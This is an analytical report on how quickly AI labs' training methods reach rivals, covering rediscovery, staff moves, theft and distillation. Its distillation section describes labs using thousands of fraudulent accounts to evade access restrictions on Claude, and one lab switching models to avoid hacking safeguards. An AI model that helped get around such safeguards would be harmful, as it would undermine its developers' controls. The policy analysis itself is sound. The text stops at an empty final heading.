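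Epoch AI compares AI breakthroughs to the four-minute mile, because once one lab has succeeded, others realise that they can too. Its example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. DeepMind at first revealed only the outline of the design, without the exact architecture or training techniques. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold probably used about half as much training compute. The outline was therefore enough to reach most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and the withheld details may account for much of the remaining ten points.

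Cottier similarly estimates that, for GPT-3, lacking the code delayed other developers by weeks, while not knowing the result delayed them by about six months. Epoch AI also repeats an unconfirmed rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. If it is true, the announcement revealed most of what a capable rival needed to reproduce the method.

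### Public-key cryptography: one to five years

People used to have to share a secret key before they could exchange encrypted messages, and delivering keys by courier was slow and expensive. With public-key cryptography, they don't need to share a secret key. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps secret a second key that decrypts it. The method relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse, such as multiplying two large prime numbers.

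In the late 1960s everyone thought it obvious that secure communication required a shared secret. James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that there was therefore "no incentive to look for something so clearly impossible". He changed his mind when he read a wartime report from Bell Telephone. It proposed that the listener add noise to the line and then subtract it, which would hide the conversation from an eavesdropper without any key. In January 1970 Ellis wrote an internal report proving that written messages could have the same property. The proof relied on look-up tables far too large for anyone to build.

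GCHQ's experts accepted the proof but could not find a practical version. According to *The Alternative History of Public-Key Cryptography* (Singh, 1999), Clifford Cocks, a young number theorist, joined the agency in September 1973, and about six weeks later his mentor mentioned the problem to him as a curiosity. Cocks, who didn't know that others had failed, solved it the same day in about half an hour. His friend Malcolm Williamson refused to believe the solution, tried to find the flaw, and came up with another solution.

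Outside GCHQ, Ralph Merkle proposed a way to agree on a key in public for a term paper at Berkeley in autumn 1974. His teacher couldn't understand it, and Merkle dropped the course. Whitfield Diffie had the idea of a public key at Stanford in May 1975. He later wrote in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* (1988) that the discovery was recognizing that two apparently impossible problems could be solved at all. He and Martin Hellman wrote a paper that December and sent it to colleagues at once. Their *New Directions in Cryptography*, published in November 1976, described the problem of building a full public-key system as "still largely open". By the following April, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT had a solution, now known as RSA.

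| Discovery | In secret at GCHQ | Outside | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure messages need no shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Merkle, autumn 1974; Diffie, May 1975 | About 5 years |
| Encryption based on multiplying primes (RSA) | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Agreeing on a key by exponentiation | Williamson, 1974 or 1975 | Hellman, May 1976 | 1 to 2 years |

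The dates of the secret work come from GCHQ's own papers, which it made public only in 1997, as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* notes. But Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* reports that experts consider the papers genuine, and *Going to War over Prime Numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim of parallel invention.

Two of these multiple discoveries are close matches. Cocks's method is a special case of RSA, and Williamson's key exchange is the same as Diffie and Hellman's, except that theirs requires one of the numbers to be prime. But Merkle's first scheme was much weaker than later ones. One user sends a million small puzzles, and the other solves one to obtain a key. Diffie estimated that this would take the users a few minutes and an eavesdropper about a year. With RSA, an eavesdropper would have needed a million years,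 according to *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography* (1978, reprinted in Hellman 2002). A list of multiple discoveries would credit Merkle and Diffie with the same idea, although only one line of work soon led to a system that secure.

The case also shows that it matters who is searching. GCHQ's staff knew from January 1970 that a solution existed in principle, yet needed 46 months to find a practical one. Ellis admits that his number theory was weak, and someone strong in the subject found the solution soon after hearing the problem. Outsiders took 16 months to get from Diffie and Hellman's first preprint to RSA. The comparison is rough, because the preprint did not contain everything that Rivest and his colleagues later used. Still, a question posed publicly could reach mathematicians whom a secret agency would not have thought to ask.

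### Differential cryptanalysis: about sixteen years

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is a cipher that IBM developed around 1974 and the US government adopted in 1977. It scrambles a message in 16 rounds, each of which mixes in part of a secret key. Differential cryptanalysis is a way to recover the key. The attacker has the machine encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in chosen bits, then studies how the differences change.

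The attack works because the key cancels out. Suppose that *a* and *b* are the corresponding parts of two messages and *k* is the part of the key that the cipher combines with each. Using ⊕ for an operation that marks the bits in which two strings differ,

(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*.

An attacker who doesn't know *k* therefore still knows the difference at this point. Each round then passes the bits through look-up tables, which turn some input differences into particular output differences more often than expected by chance. For one table and one input difference, eight of the 32 possible pairs produce the same output difference, while an even spread would give two for each output difference. With enough pairs, the attacker can use these biases to work out parts of the key.

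Coppersmith (1994), a member of the IBM team that designed the cipher, reports in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that the team knew of differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and designed the cipher's tables to resist it. IBM published the cipher but, after discussions with the NSA, withheld the reasons for its design. Publishing those reasons would have revealed a technique that worked against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries.

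The idea began to surface in 1988, when Bert den Boer used part of it to break FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir started work on it the same year. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Biham and Shamir followed soon afterwards. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir (1993) put the secrecy at 18 years, counting until Coppersmith confirmed that IBM had known, but outsiders had the published method after about 16.

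### Why one secret lasted so much longer

The number of people working on a problem explains only part of the difference. Few people outside government worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, and Hellman's colleagues told him he was crazy to compete with the NSA's budget. But as computers spread, anyone planning a large network could see the need for public-key methods. If every pair of users needs its own key, a network of a million people needs almost 500 billion keys. By 1978 Hellman was calling commercial interest in cryptography "almost explosive". Diffie and Merkle had each taken up the problem before they knew of the other's work.

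This demand was enough to lead outsiders to the method, even though GCHQ gave them no clue. GCHQ had decided that Cocks's method was too expensive to use (Chalkdust, *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*), so outsiders had no product to notice. If GCHQ had openly sold a machine that needed no shared key, mathematicians would probably have started searching years earlier.

Banks and companies relied on DES and wanted to know whether it was safe, so there was also demand for an attack on it. Researchers published many analyses of the cipher after 1977, but IBM had strengthened it against differential cryptanalysis, the technique those researchers lacked. Even with that technique, breaking the full DES takes more than 100 trillion chosen messages, so a researcher who had half the idea would have seen little reward for pursuing it. In 1985 David Chaum and Jan-Hendrik Evertse found a different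 attack that shortened the search for the key in versions of DES with four to six rounds instead of the full 16. They also proved that an attack of this kind can't work on eight or more rounds.

FEAL was a much easier target. Biham and Shamir say it prompted the first version of their attack, and other researchers published related work within about two years of den Boer's. In terms of the search model, outsiders had something close to a shared blind spot for more than a decade, then needed only a short search once a weaker cipher had revealed the idea.

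DES did contain a clue, because its tables resisted the attack far better than random ones would have. But IBM kept this strength secret, and most outsiders suspected that its silence about the design concealed a deliberate weakness.

Two cases can't establish how long secrets usually last, and in both, someone else eventually found the secret and the original owners admitted they had known it. When Biham and Shamir asked Coppersmith whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES his team had known, he refused to answer.

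### Which conditions hold for AI training methods?

Far more people are looking for new methods in AI than were in cryptography in the 1970s. At least a dozen companies in the United States, China and Europe have the staff and money to look for better training methods. Demand for new methods is also stronger, because a lab that falls behind loses customers within months. Both conditions shorten the search, and AI systems that carry out research could shorten it further.

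Rivals usually have good clues when a method gives a model a new ability. The lab sells access to the model, so rivals can test it and see what kinds of mistakes it makes. Hoogland argued in *o1 a technical primer* that OpenAI had revealed enough about its reasoning model to sharply narrow the possible methods. A rival can also tell when it has succeeded, because its own model's scores rise. For methods like these, rediscovery within months is more plausible than the years it took in either cryptographic case.

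Methods that only make training cheaper are harder to notice. A rival may see a better model or a lower price, but it can't easily tell whether the cause was a data filter, a new optimiser, more chips or a willingness to lose money. Similarly, anyone could inspect the tables in DES without learning why IBM had chosen them. Fewer labs can search for a method that helps only in very large training runs, because most can't afford the experiments. Under the simple model, the wait triples if four labs can search instead of twelve.

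A lab can hide a method's existence most completely by keeping the resulting model inside the company. Rivals are then in the position of cryptographers before Diffie, who had no reason to think the problem could be solved. But the lab also gives up the money it would have earned from selling the model, so a commercial lab is unlikely to do this for long unless the model is worth more in its own research.

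Widespread secrecy could also slow rediscovery over time by reducing what the labs have in common. According to Clancy, after the First World War cut scientific contact between the two sides, citations to the other side's papers fell by 85% relative to their earlier share, and the two sides' research topics drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on a problem for 20 years before he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done extensive work on such questions. AI labs are much less isolated than these scientists were. Several leading Chinese developers still publish their methods, and researchers at rival American companies often live in the same city and change employers.

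## How much escapes through staff moves, conversation and theft?

Nobody has measured how fast training methods spread between AI labs through staff moves, conversation and theft. A 1985 survey of American industry found that rivals generally learned how a new product worked within about a year. Methods probably pass between neighbouring AI labs within months. Many leading labs are in California, where an employee can leave one lab and start at a direct competitor the next day. American law punishes people who copy files but does little to stop them from using what they remember. The best-documented theft from a leading developer involved chips and data-centre software, so it is weak evidence about the theft of training methods.

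### What a departing researcher can take

In the United States, people who change jobs keep their general skills and knowledge of the industry, but may not use their old employer's trade secrets. Most states define a trade secret as information that has economic value because it is not generally known, and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret (Gilson 1999, *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*). An engineer who leaves a lab can therefore use their general skill at running large experiments, but not the lab's unpublished data mixture.

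Knowledge of what failed is harder to classify. Suppose a researcher knows that their old lab spent three months on an approach that didn't work. The definition is broad enough to cover this knowledge, since a rival would pay to avoid losing the same three months. But the researcher can use it by not proposing the experiment, which a court couldn't easily detect.

Gilson thinks trade-secret law does little to slow the movement of staff. The old employer has to show that the information was not generally known, that it had guarded the information properly and that the new employer misappropriated it. Settling these questions usually requires a trial, which is slow and expensive and can reveal the secret to more people. A company that sues its former engineers also finds it harder to hire new ones. Former employers rarely win when the departing employee took nothing tangible, but they have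 a much stronger case when the employee copied documents.

xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how much a company has to prove. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in September 2025 after eight employees left for OpenAI at about the same time. It accused two of them of taking source code while they were in contact with an OpenAI recruiter, according to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had alleged no misconduct by OpenAI itself.

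xAI tried again with a complaint about one senior engineer, Xuechen Li. Lin dismissed that version on 15 June and barred xAI from amending it. As Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports, she found that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything about its Grok chatbot, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) adds that, in Lin's view, asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. The ruling leaves open whether any of xAI's know-how reached OpenAI. It does suggest that a lab can question its recruits about their old jobs at little legal risk, even if a recruit who answers too fully might break the law.

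### Why California matters

Employers elsewhere have a stronger tool, the non-compete agreement, in which an employee promises not to work for a competitor, typically for one to two years after leaving. The employer doesn't have to prove that anyone used a secret. The agreement can also outlast the competitive value of what the employee knows, which Gilson estimated lasts no more than a year or two in high-technology industries.

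California makes non-compete agreements void. Its rule, now section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code, dates from the 1870s and had nothing to do with technology. Massachusetts enforces non-competes if they are reasonable, and its courts granted eight of the ten preliminary injunctions that employers sought between February 1994 and July 1996. Gilson argues that this difference helps explain why Silicon Valley overtook Route 128, the technology district outside Boston. Engineers in California moved freely and took what they had learned with them, so each company lost some secrets but gained from everyone else's. No company would have chosen this alone, since each would prefer to keep its own staff while hiring from its neighbours.

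The evidence for the argument is suggestive. Gilson cites a finding that semiconductor engineers with patents changed jobs within Silicon Valley eight times as often as similar engineers did around Route 128. But the two regions also differed in culture, which the scholar AnnaLee Saxenian considered the main cause. Another common figure, from the Cato Institute's *Should Noncompetes Be Enforced*, is less useful. It found that a man in California's computer industry was 56% more likely to change jobs in a given month than the average Californian. Both live under the same law, so the comparison doesn't show that the law is the reason.

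Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind holds some of its staff in Britain to paid non-competes of up to a year. AI moves so fast that the specific methods a researcher knows will probably be largely outdated after 12 months, though their general skill will hold up much better.

### How the number of people who know affects the wait

A simple model combines the effects of the law and the number of people who know a method. If *n* people know the method, each has a probability *p* of joining a rival in a given year, and a share *q* of those who move pass it on, then the first leak takes 1/(*npq*) years on average. The table uses an invented *p* of 5%.

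| People who know the method | Every mover passes it on | One mover in ten passes it on | Every mover passes it on, after a 12-month non-compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.8 months | 8 months | 12.8 months |
| 100 | 2.4 months | 24 months | 14.4 months |
| 30 | 8 months | 80 months | 20 months |
| 10 | 24 months | 240 months | 36 months |

A non-compete adds a full year to the wait in each row, but only if it binds everyone who knows the method. If 30 of the 100 people work in California and the other 70 work in Britain under non-competes, the average wait falls from 14.4 months to a little under seven. A lab with offices in both places therefore gets much less protection from its British non-competes than their length suggests, unless only its British staff know the method.

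The model probably overstates the wait in one respect, because rivals don't recruit at random. A lab can make offers to the people most likely to know the method it wants. The model also assumes that one person can carry a method. That is reasonable for a short idea, but a lab may need to hire several people to reconstruct a long training pipeline, and much of the know-how involved can't be written down.

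### About a year in older industries

The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms on how quickly rivals learned of their plans and products. Rivals generally knew about a decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. If a product took two years to develop, rivals would therefore typically have known of it before it went on sale.

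These averages cover every route by which information leaked, so they can't show how much of it moved with staff. They may also overstate how long leaks took, because a firm doesn't necessarily notice when a rival learns its secret. A rival that learns how a product works still has more work to do before it can make one.

AI methods seem to spread in less than a year. DeepSeek released a reasoning model a little over four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, and the best open-weight models trail the leaders by four to eight months in total. If leaks took a year, developers would have to catch up almost entirely by other routes, such as rediscovering methods or copying from a model's outputs. That is possible, especially for Chinese labs, which hire less from the leading American ones. Among American labs, the outline of an important method seems more likely to leak in a few months than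 in a year, because staff move between companies without a waiting period and rivals can recruit for a particular skill as soon as a new model shows that it exists.

The most visible test of what hiring can do began in the summer of 2025, when Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new lab. Meta was still far behind in February 2026, but nearly caught up in April with Muse Spark. The recruits therefore took nine or ten months to help produce a competitive model. Meta already had plenty of chips, so a shortage of them probably had not held it back.

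This is consistent with the recruits having brought the missing know-how, but it doesn't prove they did. By then DeepSeek and others had published working recipes for reasoning models, which Meta could have used without hiring anyone. Good researchers can also help a lab by making better decisions, without passing on their old employer's secrets.

### Theft and bugging

Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, began copying confidential files in May 2022, while a Chinese start-up was recruiting him. By April 2023 he had uploaded more than 2,000 pages to a personal account (Voice of America, *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets*, 2026). He founded his own company in China that year and told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded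 the files to his own computer.

Police arrested Ding in March 2024, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the seven espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the seven theft convictions. The judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay almost $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the US government imposed sanctions on his company and on four entities linked to the Chinese investor MiraclePlus.

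The files described the chips, other hardware and software platform that Google's data centres use to train large models, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). They would have helped a follower build a computing cluster, but not choose its data or rewards. The delay before conviction and the crudeness of the theft matter more for training methods. The conviction came 44 months after the first copying, far longer than most AI secrets stay valuable. Ding took files for almost a year in a theft that the judge called "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, so a more careful thief could presumably have taken more.

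In a second criminal case, prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI product engineer of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case* reports that a court ordered the engineer to stay in custody after prosecutors pointed to "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia". The charge is unproven, but a recorder would be more useful for stealing training methods than for stealing weights, because a method can be short enough to explain aloud.

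Known cases are a poor guide to how much thieves take. The cases that reach court mostly involve people caught planting equipment or copying files, which leaves records on a company's computers. A conversation over dinner leaves no such records.

### RAND on why methods are hard to contain

Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, examine how labs could protect their methods better. Their report, for the research organisation RAND, draws on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts, mostly in security. They divide what they call algorithmic insights into three categories:

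- Pretraining insights include architectures, training algorithms, rules for scaling up a model, and ways to select and clean data.
- Post-training insights improve a base model cheaply, for example through reinforcement learning from human feedback.
- Inference insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or more capable when people use it.

A lab can keep a model's weights, which are a very large file, on a few guarded servers. Training methods are harder to contain because they are scattered across code, documents, chat messages, whiteboards and the memories of everyone who works with them. Many are also simple enough to pass on in conversation, so a valuable method is not necessarily hard to steal. Workshop participants thought that an idea as valuable as the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

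Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain a lab's methods, including six they added to RAND's earlier list for model weights. Among the six are former employees, conversations in which a skilled questioner draws out information, and people who read a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts judged some routes, such as former employees and exposed passwords, feasible even for an amateur with a few days and $1,000, because they depend on the lab's own mistakes. AI tools inside the lab are a newer risk, since a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may suggest a secret technique to an engineer who isn't permitted to see it.

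The report then sets out five levels of security, each adding to the one before. The table gives examples of the measures that affect staff and conversation.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 | Software that detects intruders on important computers |
| 2 | A professional with up to $10,000 | Sharing only with teams that need to know, security training, exit procedures |
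| 3 | A criminal group with up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments with their own confidentiality agreements, screening of new staff, monitoring for unusual behaviour |
| 4 | A state agency with up to $10 million | False information planted to trace leaks, travel rules, review of publications, searches on leaving work |
| 5 | A top-priority state operation with up to $1 billion | Security clearances, no remote work, living quarters on site |

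RAND leaves each lab to decide which methods to protect. It says that labs could probably start on the first three security levels now, and that those which may need the top two should plan early, because secure buildings and staff vetting can take years to set up. The experts agreed that the most important defence is compartments, which limit each person to part of the lab's secrets. They disagreed about whether the strictest measures are worth the harm to research, which often depends on combining ideas from several teams.

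Compartments also limit what researchers know, and so what they can take with them if they resign and lawfully join a competitor. Most of the other measures are aimed at theft and carelessness, and do nothing about such moves. In the simple model above, reducing the number of people who know a method from 300 to 30 makes the average wait ten times as long if none of them is bound by a non-compete, as in California.

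### Redwood on how little there may be to steal

Buck and Anders take the opposing view, that a leak would not reveal much, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. Buck, a well-connected outside researcher, compares the private information he would get from working at a frontier lab with everything that will be public or circulating as rumour at a later date. He guesses that seeing 2.5 months ahead would be as useful for making AI go well as having the lab's information now. His estimate is close to the median answer from the lab employees he asked.

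Buck considers algorithms and architecture the least important part of what insiders know, and doubts that the companies have much "secret sauce". His main evidence is that open-weight models are not far behind, even though their developers have less compute and worse data. Outsiders can also learn a good deal about how training works from those models. He concedes that their developers have probably trained on the outputs of closed models, so the gap in methods may be larger than the small gap in performance suggests.

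He names three past secrets that did matter:

- Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how to divide compute between a larger model and more data, before DeepMind published them.
- OpenAI learned well before others that scaling up reinforcement learning for agents would not by itself bring massive gains.
- OpenAI kept its use of reinforcement learning on chains of thought quiet at first. Buck has heard that it wrongly assumed the other companies already knew.

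It is hard to tell how a method spread from one lab to another. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic and could have brought the scaling laws with them, but both labs were training larger and larger models and could also have found the laws separately.

Buck evidently learns a lot through conversation. Employees tell him things that their employers would not mind him knowing, others sometimes volunteer what look like important commercial secrets, and he often hears about one company from friends at another. His estimate of 2.5 months therefore applies to someone who already benefits from leaks. A developer in Hangzhou or Paris without such friends would gain more from working inside the lab.

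Buck's figure also isn't an estimate of the secrecy delay, because he counts only information that bears on safety. He says no publicly known architecture change since GPT-1 has been important for understanding alignment. A data filter that halves the cost of training could save a rival months, but it would hardly matter for his purposes.

### What each view implies for the delay

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that theft or leakage could compress years of progress for an adversary. They cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold reduction each year. A follower that missed a full year of this progress, and whose computing power quadrupled each year, would need about nine and a half months (ln 3 / ln 4 years) to make up for it with more compute. Making up for two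 missed years would take 19 months. But labs published many of the methods behind that estimate, so a real follower misses only part of each year's progress. A single stolen method would usually save it months. Theft would save it years only if it had fallen behind on many methods at once or on one that extra compute can't replace.

Both views are compatible with a short delay today. If RAND's experts are right, valuable methods escape quickly because labs guard them loosely, and limiting more strictly which staff know them could keep some secret for much longer. If Buck is right, followers would gain little from the secrets that remain, so tighter security would hardly lengthen the delay. Statistical estimates of the value of the leading labs' know-how are too imprecise to show which view is right. A better test would be whether a lab's rivals fell further behind after it moved from the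 second of RAND's security levels to the fourth, while their supply of chips stayed on trend. If they did, leaks had been helping them.

Buck expects the insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term, as competition pushes labs to release models sooner, and then perhaps to grow. If a company got well ahead because its own AI systems were speeding up its research, it would have less reason to release its best models, and its staff might gossip less. Outsiders would then be unable to see what is possible by using those models, and would hear less about how they work.

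## How much can rivals learn by copying a model's outputs?

A rival can copy part of what a model does by training its own model on the first model's answers, which is called distillation. Keeping training methods secret doesn't prevent this, because the rival needs access to the model, not the method. Anthropic has accused seven Chinese labs of distilling its Claude models without permission, one of them through more than 150 million exchanges. Distillation can start only when the model is available, and it works better for some tasks than others. In one experiment, it raised a small model's score by about 50 points on easy mathematics problems and by at most five on harder ones. Researchers still disagree about how much distillation has helped the leading Chinese labs catch up.

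### How distillation works

The model that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. The student's developer goes through five steps:

1. It chooses prompts. As the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) explains, the choice and number of prompts let a developer target specific skills. To improve a student's programming, for example, it could send the teacher thousands of faulty programs to repair.
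2. It collects the teacher's answers, along with any intermediate reasoning the teacher shows.
3. It filters them, throwing out wrong or badly written answers. In mathematics and code, a program can do much of the checking.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the answers that remain.
5. It continues with reinforcement learning on the student's own attempts.

In the fourth step, the training program adjusts the student's weights to reduce

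L = −Σ<sub>t</sub> ln *p*(*y<sub>t</sub>* | *x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>t−1</sub>)

Here *x* is the prompt, *y<sub>t</sub>* is token number *t* of the teacher's answer, and *p* is the probability the student assigned to that token given everything before it. A token assigned a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the total, while one assigned 90% adds 0.1. Training therefore changes the student most at the tokens to which it assigned the lowest probability.

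The original 2015 form of distillation used the probabilities that the model being copied gave to every possible next token. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, points out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects) that companies selling access to their models don't provide these probabilities. A rival can see, for example, that the model wrote "seven", but not that "eight" was almost as likely.

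A teacher can also help with the fifth step by grading the student's attempts, or by writing practice problems along with the tests that check them. Labs routinely use their own large models in these ways to build smaller and cheaper ones. The dispute is about using a competitor's model this way, which the terms of service usually forbid.

### What the copy contains

Distillation copies a model's behaviour without revealing how it was trained. Suppose a lab has found a secret reward that makes its model check its own work. The model's answers will contain checks, and a student model trained on them will learn to check too, even though its developer never learns about the reward. But if the secret is an optimiser that halves the compute needed for training, the answers contain no trace of it, and the student's developer still needs the full amount. Distillation therefore weakens secrecy most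 for methods that give a model new abilities and least for methods that save compute.

Copying outputs also leaves the follower dependent on the leader for its next improvement. Epoch AI thinks that training on a rival's outputs mainly helps a lab catch up and gives it little chance of overtaking. However, a model trained on another model's outputs can sometimes surpass it. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus inside the company. But Anthropic had all its own methods for the rest of the training, and an outside copier would not have them.

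### What Anthropic says it found

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges. The labs concentrated on programming, reasoning and the use of software tools, where Anthropic considers Claude strongest. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning.

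The numbers were much larger in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which appeared in September and named four more labs.

| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
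| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure | |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | Not accused | No figure | |

These figures come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check them. Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses, request data and, in some cases, information from other companies, and says it has high confidence in the results. Its count for Alibaba also rose quickly. In June, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had told US senators of nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. Either the traffic grew rapidly over the summer or Anthropic later traced more of it to Alibaba.

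An exchange also isn't necessarily a training example. Anthropic says that Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers, saving at least some of them for training. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary research work, such as improving its training infrastructure, which can speed up a rival without any distillation.

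### Why copying has to wait for release

If a leader keeps a finished model inside the company for *r* months, and copying takes *d* months after release, then copying gives followers the capability after *r* + *d* months. If their other routes, such as rediscovery, would take *m* months, they wait for whichever is shorter:

wait = min(*r* + *d*, *m*)

Suppose that *d* is two months and *m* is eight (invented figures). If the leader releases its model at once, followers match it after two months. If it waits four months, they match it after six. Waiting longer than six months adds no further delay, because followers would rediscover the methods by month eight anyway. In practice, a longer wait would probably also increase *m*, since rivals can't learn what is possible from an unreleased model.

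Collecting a model's answers takes little of the time needed to copy it. Anthropic released a new Claude model while MiniMax was copying an older one, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Alibaba's traffic later peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day. At that rate, a lab could match MiniMax's total of 13 million in under five days. Filtering the answers, training on them and testing the result take longer.

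Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected organisations can use. Its staff were using a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, but the public had no model of that class until Fable 5 came out on 9 June. Limiting access therefore seems to have delayed copying by about three and a half months, unless some attempts went undetected.

Restricting a single skill is less effective if a competitor's model has the same skill. According to Anthropic, Z.ai tried to copy Fable's hacking ability before it released GLM-5.3, but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then turned to another American lab's top model, whose safeguards they thought were weaker, and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers. GLM-5.3 still came close to Mythos Preview in hacking by September. Z.ai therefore didn't need to copy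 Mythos or Fable to gain this skill, though the other American model may have helped a great deal.

### Accusations and replies

OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs automatically and had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. In a memorandum on 23 April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation through tens of thousands of accounts. He also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of the AI ecosystem, as the Institute for Law & AI notes. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the administration planned to share intelligence with American labs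 and help them build defences. Lawfare called these measures underwhelming, and Just Security argues for export restrictions and sanctions on the labs responsible.

According to the memorandum, models distilled this way look comparable to the original on selected benchmarks but don't match its full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied a day later that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, citing the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

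In July Kratsios claimed more specifically that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop Kimi K3 (quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026)). Three US security agencies repeated the claim in a joint advisory on 8 September (described in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*). The agencies named six companies and said Moonshot had used 18 American models, including Fable 5, for Kimi K2 and K3.

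There is little public evidence for the claim about Fable. Fable 5 had been out for only 37 days when Moonshot announced K3, so copying it could have affected only the last stages of K3's training. In its September account, Anthropic says most of the customer requests Moonshot passed on went to Opus models. Anthropic mentions a single distillation case involving Fable or Mythos-class models there, and the only attempt to distill Fable it describes is Z.ai's. The government may have evidence that it hasn't published.

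OpenAI was slower to accuse Moonshot. In July its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). By 30 September OpenAI was alleging wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

The accused companies have said little. TechInformed reported that none of the three labs named in February had responded by publication. Alibaba had not responded to the state-run Global Times when it published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later. Tian called distillation a widely used industry technique and the accusations an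 attempt to hold China back.

China's Ministry of Commerce has replied more directly. Its *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* rejects the accusation about K3 and adds that distillation is common in both countries. Both governments therefore accept that the technique is ordinary, but disagree about whether Chinese labs used it on American models without permission.

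### A controlled experiment

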